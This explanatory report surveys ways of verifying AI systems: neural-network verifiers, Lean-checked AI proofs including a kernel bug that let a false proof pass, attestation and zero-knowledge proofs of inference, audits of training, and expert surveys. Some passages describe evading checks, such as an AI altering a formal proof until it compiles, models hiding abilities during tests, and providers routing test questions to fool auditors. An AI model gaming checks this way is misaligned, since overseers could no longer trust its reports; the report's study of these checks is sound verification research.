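For a small neural network, software can often prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, or find an input that violates it. Nobody can yet do this for the general behaviour of a large language model. But some of a model's answers can be proved correct without examining the model, and mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Answers that rely on cited documents are much harder to check.

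### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification of a network starts with a set of inputs and a property that the output should have for all of them. Software called a verifier then returns a proof or a counterexample, or stops without an answer when time runs out.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The claim that y never exceeds 1.5 is false, and x₁ = x₂ = 1 is a counterexample, because it gives y = 2. The claim that y is never negative is true, but proving it takes some work.

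The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each part in turn:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
- y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to be −1, x₁ + x₂ would have to be 0 while x₁ − x₂ was 1, which is impossible. Interval bounds miss this because they treat the two terms as if they had separate inputs.

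Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU returns its input unchanged, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ is less than x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y = x₁ + x₂. Neither result can be negative, and the two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Each split can double the number of cases, and 300 units could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ of them. Verifiers therefore look for tighter bounds before they split. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for the second ReLU gives

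y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5.

This is better than −1, but a split is still needed here. In a larger network, such bounds settle many cases at once, and the verifier splits only the rest. The leading verifiers combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run the calculations on graphics chips.

### What current verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools. The table shows the best result by any single tool on each of five sets of problems. A problem counts as solved if the tool gave a correct proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit.

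| Network | Weights | Property | Time per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys stated rules | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power grid control | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings stay close to the grid's limits | 10 minutes on average | 68 of 69 |
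| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

Verification tools have improved a lot on the collision-avoidance problems. When researchers first verified these networks, each problem took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 problems within the time limit.

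The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That figure depends on the choice of problems and can't be applied to language models. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million weights, about a sixtieth as many as an 8-billion-weight language model. The competition also included two transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but their designers had shrunk them to fewer than 80,000 weights each and at most three layers to make verification feasible.

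Verifiers also have bugs. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong result, and the fourth-placed tool had 94 errors, a count that includes missing counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no errors, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A reported proof is harder to check unless the verifier writes out its steps, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring verifiers to do this is a long-term goal.

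Some developers train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One such image classifier in the competition labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A classifier trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct for 35.5%.

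### Could an advanced AI system come with a guarantee?

In 2024, a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which would extend this kind of proof from a network's outputs to their effects in the world. It has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
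- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A proof covers situations nobody thought to test, but it applies to the real world only as far as the world model and the specification are right.

In one set of VNN-COMP problems, tools must check whether a controller keeps a drone stable. The world model is a small neural network that imitates the drone's motion in two dimensions. The best tools solved all 80 problems, but their proofs apply only to this network. If a real drone moves differently, for example because a rotor is worn, the guarantee no longer applies.

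Specifying harm is harder than modelling a drone. Of the two chatbot sentence classifiers in the table, one has to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other works with medical questions. Nobody can write a formula for every way of asking such a question, so the designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The property to prove is that every point in the box gets the right label. A proof would not cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The two top tools found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but this doesn't show that the classifiers would mislabel real users' questions that often.

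Recognising a kind of question is also much simpler than avoiding harm. A specification for "never harms a patient" would have to cover correct advice that the patient misunderstands, a warning that comes too late, and harms that nobody has thought of yet.

A possible reply is that a specification doesn't need to define all harm. It could forbid a few measurable things, such as exceeding the safe load on a power line, and a cautious world model could allow for a wide range of conditions. This is convincing for controllers with narrow tasks. It is much less so for a general assistant, whose worst effects may come through what people do with its advice. AI systems are making proofs much cheaper to write, as the next examples show, but people still have to decide what the proof should be about. (A later section covers how highly researchers rate formal verification.)

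### Checking the answer instead of the model

When a model's answer is a mathematical proof, a computer can check the proof without anyone having to verify the model. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are far too many steps for people. Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a relatively small program, checks every step in the same way whether a mathematician or an AI model wrote it.

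Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales estimates the work on the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about stacking spheres, at about 20 person-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

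1. **The formal statement is right.** It is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it carefully. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
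4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked from an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a separate check of all 175,187 files on university computers. It found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves exactly the same statements. Rubinstein ran six checkers on this version, and all accepted it.

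### How far can the checker be trusted?

A checker guarantees that the stated theorem follows from the axioms, provided the checker has no relevant bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The Lean checker accepted it, although it was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

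An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the false proof. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues from this that independent checkers add little, and reports no known case of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, draws a different conclusion. The false proof needed unrelated bugs in two programs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected it. The episode is better evidence for keeping checkers up to date than for doing without them.

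Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under developer Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if the set theory behind it is consistent. It doesn't rule out bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so the team made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to occur.

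Both accepted the Riemann proof. The checking is still somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a false Riemann proof would now have to get past several different programs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

None of these checks shows which model wrote a proof. The next section covers the separate problem of proving that a particular model ran.

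### What people still have to read

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof of it. A misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof and a careless reader would think the real theorem had been proved.

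In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper on a question open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because it uses definitions that experts had already vetted.

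A formal proof of a theorem doesn't show that the written proof is correct. When an AI system translates a paper into Lean, it can change the argument until the code compiles. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is still proved, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't rely on the Lean check for that step.

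Verifying the Riemann proof can make mathematicians sure that the hypothesis is true long before most of them understand why. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but the 22 November draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

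### Checking cited answers

Most answers from language models can't be proved the way a theorem can, but a model that answers from documents can cite a source for each statement. Two measures assess these citations. **Citation recall** is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations, counting only statements that need a source. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

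Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten factual statements. Eight have one citation each, two have none, and six of the eight citations fully support their statements. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Both numbers are necessary, because an answer with only one citation, which supported its statement, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Neither measure shows whether the sources are true, so an answer that accurately repeats a retracted study can score 100% on both.

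Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026), in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, tested five tools that answer questions about research papers, including ChatPDF and Humata. The tools generally summarised the papers accurately but were less reliable at extracting precise information. The passages they highlighted as sources often didn't correspond to their answers, a problem similar to low citation precision, so researchers had to search the paper themselves. Dathe and colleagues also tested literature search tools, which they consider unsuitable for systematic reviews because the results were hard to reproduce and the tools revealed little about how they chose their sources.

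A mismatched passage doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, since the right passage may be elsewhere in the paper. Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a faulty step even if the theorem were true, but a question-answering tool can display a true answer beside an irrelevant passage without warning. Software can check that a quotation appears word for word in the cited document. Whether the quotation supports the answer depends on its meaning, so a person or another language model has to judge that, and the model can also be wrong.

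## How can outsiders check a developer's claims?

Outsiders can check some claims about a model without seeing its weights. However, the methods that give the strongest evidence are still prototypes, and providers today can usually show an auditor only a log they wrote themselves.

In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended ten mechanisms for making developers' claims easier to check. It calls a claim verifiable if evidence and arguments can show that it is likely or unlikely to be true, which is a looser standard than mathematical proof. The mechanisms are:

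- **Institutional:** third-party audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents.
- **Software:** audit trails, interpretability, and machine learning that protects privacy.
- **Hardware:** secure hardware for AI, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for academic researchers.

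Several of these now exist. Chip makers sell secure hardware that can run language models, Anthropic has a red team, and cloud services offer logs that can serve as audit trails. Interpretability has become a large research field, though its tools are still unreliable. Outside audits, covered in a later section, also take place. Bounties and academic access to computing power let more people look for faults, but they can't settle whether a specific claim is true.

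### Is this the model the auditor tested?

Suppose a hospital pays a company for answers from a language model that an auditor tested in March. Before the test, the company can publish a hash of the model's weights, which is a short code computed from them. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. The hash is therefore a commitment to one set of weights that doesn't reveal them. The auditor hashes the file under test and confirms that the result matches the published hash.

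A plain hash does not hide text that others can guess. If the company hashed a one-line system prompt (hidden instructions that it adds to every request), a competitor could hash likely prompts until one matched. Commitments to short texts therefore include a secret random number.

By December, the hospital sees the model's answers but not the file on the server, so the company could publish the right hash but run a cheaper model. It could also keep the weights and change something else that affects the answers. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes that providers also commit to their number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing each word.

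Attestation by secure hardware can connect the commitment to the server. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. The chip runs the program in encrypted memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read.
2. It computes a measurement, which is a hash of the program's initial code and configuration.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number, so that the company can't reuse an old report.
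4. The chip signs the measurement and the number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

The hospital then compares the measurement with the one recorded during the auditor's test, while the weights stay secret. A match shows that the same program started on a genuine chip, but if that program loads its weights later without checking their hash, the match is no evidence about the weights.

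The hospital also has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. Song notes that the method does not extend to some AI chips, including TPUs and Trainium. Physical access is another weakness, because the company under suspicion often controls the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's documentation for secure computing on its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee.

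The hardware is on sale, but AI companies have been slow to use it to prove things to customers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published with the security firm Pattern Labs, presents a design in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read users' data. According to noze, the 2025 document is presented as a sketch of early research. In production, the available evidence is a log, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not log requests by default. A log can help an honest company reconstruct what happened, but it is weak evidence against a dishonest one because the company writes the log itself. Song rejects signed receipts for the same reason.

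### Did this model produce this answer?

Some services appear to sell one model under another's name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini that had been used in 187 research papers. In closer tests of three resellers, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their style of answering, and 3 more differed substantially from the official versions. Failing the test doesn't prove that a reseller substituted another model, and resellers can change models at any time, so a pass applies only to the days of the test.

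#### Statistical tests

A buyer who sees only a service's text output can collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed the problem this way. The provider commits only to a model name, and the buyer needs the weights or another trusted source of the model's answers.

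*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied how a provider could replace the model it advertises with a cheaper one without being detected. The provider could serve a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Classifiers trained to distinguish such copies' text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The provider could also send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and send those to the advertised model. Asking the model its name does not help, because a system prompt can make it give a different name.

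Honest providers cause a separate problem. They choose different settings for randomness, penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts, usually without documenting any of this. A test that compares them with a single reference copy may accuse them falsely. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by scoring every response under the claimed model:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

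The surprise of a word is −log of the probability that the model gave it. A response's score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which its total surprise exceeds the expected total. If the expected total is 40, the standard deviation is 5 and the actual total is 60, z is 4. The test first finds the randomness setting at which the batch's scores balance around zero, which accounts for most legitimate differences. It then counts the responses that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

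An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. Across 26 offerings that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, the test never detected substitution at 10% of requests and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

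An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), was better than older tests at detecting quantized copies. After the *API-TAIL* team adjusted it to tolerate the same honest settings, it detected none of the 10% substitutions tested. Its earlier advantage may therefore be of little use to buyers who don't know a provider's settings.

#### Running the model again

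A checker who holds the weights can also repeat the computation. With *TOPLOC*, the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's activations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the checker compares it with the activations from a new run. In the paper's tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Exact comparison is harder because different chips round numbers differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding, so inspectors could demand identical results. The hospital can't use either method because it will never receive the weights of a commercial model.

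#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. A company commits to its model's weights once. For each request from a hospital, it produces a proof that the committed weights turn the prompt into the answer, and the hospital checks the proof on an ordinary computer. The hospital sees the commitment, prompt, answer and proof, but not the weights or activations.

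Checking can be far cheaper than repeating the computation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. To check whether C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B, pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

This check takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. The chance that a wrong C passes is negligible if the entries of r are drawn at random from a large enough set of numbers. Current proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and also cover the model's other steps.

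The prover's work is still heavy. The table gives the figures for three systems, which ran on different hardware:

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | Yes |

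The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents and that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. Because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

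Anthropic's red team built FlashProve with outside collaborators. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions uses ranging from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. The overhead per GPU is about 72× relative to ordinary serving, and 94× at the heaviest load tested. At 72×, proving one answer in a hundred would add roughly 72% to the total computation.

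FlashProve is a prototype, and it does not fully prove that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Solberg, who is describing a rival system, notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser criterion. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

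Both systems also produce proofs for an integer version of the model, because floating-point results depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Sable's integer version has the same most likely next token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions in a test text. The proofs apply to what customers receive only if the company serves the integer version.

#### Proving only a sample

Song avoids the integer version by letting the company serve its normal model, record the computation and prove only randomly chosen pieces, within a tolerance for rounding. If half of the computation is bad, one random piece looks fine with probability ½, and k pieces all look fine with probability (½)ᵏ. A cheating company could prepare many proofs in private and send only one that happens to pass. Song wants the total chance of success to be below 2⁻⁴⁰ even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. This requires (½)ᵏ ×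 2⁶⁴ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰, so k must be at least 104. Song uses 105 pieces from each of three pools, or 315 in total.

This setting gives no guarantee against a company that skips slightly less than half of the work. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 pieces and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song's tests used small models. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, a proof with 153 pieces chosen using randomness from outside the company took 450 seconds.

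*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* extends sampling further. The provider takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the activations, then reveals only those along one path through the network, with the weights that connect them. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but each check covers very little of the computation and shows the checker a few of the weights.

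### Did the company train it as stated?

A claim about training, such as that the data contained no patient records, is about events that are over by the time anyone checks it. The developer can prepare by keeping a transcript of the training run, consisting of the settings, the random seed, the order of the data, and copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. It commits to the transcript with hashes.

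*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how a checker can check a training run by repeating parts of it. The checker picks some segments, starts each from its recorded checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run isn't feasible because it would take as much computation as the original training, and the company would probably refuse to hand over its data and weights.

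Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the company falsified 50 of them, or 5%. A randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 0.95. The probability that 60 random checks find at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%, for roughly 6% of the cost of the original training. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The company commits first.** It must fix the entire transcript before anyone picks the segments, and must be unable to predict the picks.
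- **A re-run always exposes a false segment.** If it did so only 80% of the time, the probability would fall to 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, about 91%.
- **The picks are independent.** Choosing 60 different segments out of 1,000 breaks this assumption slightly, but in the checker's favour.
- **At least 5% of the segments are false.** With 1%, the probability is only 45%, and reaching 95% takes 299 checks. If just one segment of the 1,000 is false, 60 checks find it 6% of the time.

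Random checks will probably expose a largely invented training transcript, but they can easily miss one small batch of patient records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines them with tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's error or in the size of the weight changes. Repeated runs don't reproduce the weights exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences and could miss a small manipulation.

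The transcript may also be genuine but incomplete. A company could train the model further after the last recorded checkpoint, so the checker should confirm that the final hash matches the weights in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that individual chips could occasionally save a signed snapshot of the weights in their memory, which a false transcript would have to match. It estimates this is one to five years away. To protect secrets, it proposes doing the re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust, so the checker can learn whether the segments match without removing the data. However, building a facility that rival companies or states both trust may be harder than doing the re-runs.

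Proving all of training in zero knowledge would remove the need for such a facility, but it is far too slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier that is small by current standards. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

### Did it pass the evaluation?

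Liang and colleagues call their own system a proof of training, but what it proves is a test result. The order of events matters:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model, and the company commits to its weights.
2. Only then does the auditor reveal the test questions.
3. The company runs the model and proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights earn the stated score.

The company can't tailor the model to questions it hasn't seen, and the auditor never sees the weights or the training data. The score can be any agreed formula, such as the average prediction error or the difference in error between two groups of patients. Proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. These times cover only each model's main operations, not a complete run. The proof applies to a copy of the model with weights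 rounded to integers, and the version on sale could score differently.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) would use secure hardware for the same purpose. The company loads the model and the auditor loads the questions into a protected machine, which runs the test and signs the result for a public registry. Users can then check that the model they are using passed. Unlike Liang's method, this keeps the questions secret from the company, so the auditor can reuse them, but everyone has to trust the chip maker.

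Governments might need this kind of evidence from one another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agreement between states to deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security. Inspectors would then have to know that the evaluated model is the one in use, which a signed score alone would not show.

A true score can also mislead. If a company commits to 20 slightly different versions of a model, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company can then publish a valid proof for that version and never mention the other 19. A registry could expose this if companies had to enter every commitment before the test, including those that later failed.

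## How high do researchers rank explainability and verifiability?

Researchers tend to rate explainability as important but not among their top priorities. Verifiability's rank depends on how the term is defined. In the most detailed survey, experts ranked tests for dangerous abilities among the most promising research areas and formal verification in the lower half. But that survey had only 53 respondents, and the larger ones asked about worries, trade-offs and forecasts instead.

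### What the surveys asked

A researcher could believe that opaque models are a serious problem, that nobody will solve it by 2028, and that research money would do more good elsewhere. This person would rate explainability high for importance and low for tractability, forecast poor odds of a solution, and perhaps name something else as their main worry.

Each survey recorded only part of such a view. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked specialists to rate research areas. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked authors of AI papers for their main worry and for their view on explanation versus accuracy. A survey in 2023 asked researchers for forecasts. The research organisation NatCen asked the British public about explanation and accuracy, and published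 the results in NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*

| Task | Who answered | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rate research areas | 53 of 515 invited experts (10%) | 21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025 |
| Name one worry, and choose a view on explanation | 4,260 of 99,516 invited authors (4%) | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| Estimate the odds of something by 2028 | 912 people, in a survey of 2,778 researchers with a 15% response rate | Autumn 2023 |
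| Choose a view on explanation (UK public) | 3,513 of 5,650 invited panel members (62%) | 25 October to 24 November 2024 |

Response rates were low in all the surveys of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The team assumes that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, a bias that a large sample would not correct.

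### A ranking of 76 research areas

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, grouped into 20 categories. They mainly invited authors of papers that were good examples of work in those areas. Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

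- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability. Seven people rated explainability, giving it a mean importance of 4 and a mean tractability of about 3.43. Its promise score is therefore about 13.7 out of a possible 25, which ranks it 40th among the 76 areas that received at least three ratings on both scales.

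The table shows nine areas related to explainability or verifiability, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning | 12 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Confidential computing | 23 | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
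| Transparency | 29 | 4.13 (8) | 3.63 (8) | 14.95 |
| Explainability | 40 | 4.00 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 13.71 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 45 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 49 | 3.57 (7) | 3.50 (6) | 12.50 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

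Some of these names are broader than they look. "Transparency" included documentation and tools for auditing, and "explainability" included measuring how faithful explanations are and designing ways to present them to users. "Feature and circuit analysis" covered methods such as sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing.

Explainability's average importance rating of 4 means that its raters agreed, on the whole, that solving it would significantly reduce severe harm. But 40 of the 76 areas averaged at least 4, and explainability ties with ten others for 30th place on importance alone.

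The definition of severe harm also puts explainability at a disadvantage. Someone refused a loan without explanation may lose a home, but the refusal causes no deaths, and it would take a great many wrong refusals to cause $10 billion in damage. Because the survey measured how much explainability would help prevent disasters, a researcher who wants explanations mainly so that people can contest decisions could still give it a low score.

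#### Validating methods or developing them

Comparisons within a category are safer than comparisons across the whole list, because everyone who chose a category saw all of its areas. The seven interpretability areas had between six and eight raters each, who must therefore have been largely the same people. Validating interpretability methods ranked first of the seven, and feature and circuit analysis ranked last.

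The gap between validation and explainability is also fairly large. If its importance stayed at 4, explainability would need a mean tractability of 4.375 to reach 17.5. Its seven raters would have had to add more than six points in total, or almost one point each.

Validation was one of only 15 areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, and one of the five on which raters agreed most closely. The case for validation has grown stronger since the ratings, because AuditBench and the other 2026 experiments showed that some interpretability tools help auditors very little.

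Raters disagreed much more about feature and circuit analysis. Their importance ratings had a variance (roughly, the average squared distance from the mean) of 2.95, higher than the 2 expected if they had picked whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random. Some rated the work very highly, while others dismissed it. Researchers later split in a similar way over sparse autoencoders.

#### Testing or proving

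The areas with "verification" or "verifiable" in their names ranked low, but verifiability also includes evaluations, which check claims about a model, such as the claim that it can't help anyone build a weapon. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas aimed to improve evaluations of dangerous abilities. Evaluations of what models know about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats came second (with a score of 20.22), and evaluations of deception, persuasion and related abilities came third (20.19). Detecting abilities that a model hides during tests came sixth and had the most raters, 16.

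These experts therefore wanted more checks on models, mainly tests and monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues also find that respondents preferred practical evaluation to theory. But the tractability statement favours work that produces results within two years, and mathematical guarantees for advanced AI would probably take longer.

Experts disagreed most about verifiable architectures, the area that includes the guaranteed safe AI proposal described earlier. The variance was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. Twelve experts rated this area, one of the larger samples in the table, so a single outlier is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The score is middling because some raters expect a lot from such designs and others expect almost nothing.

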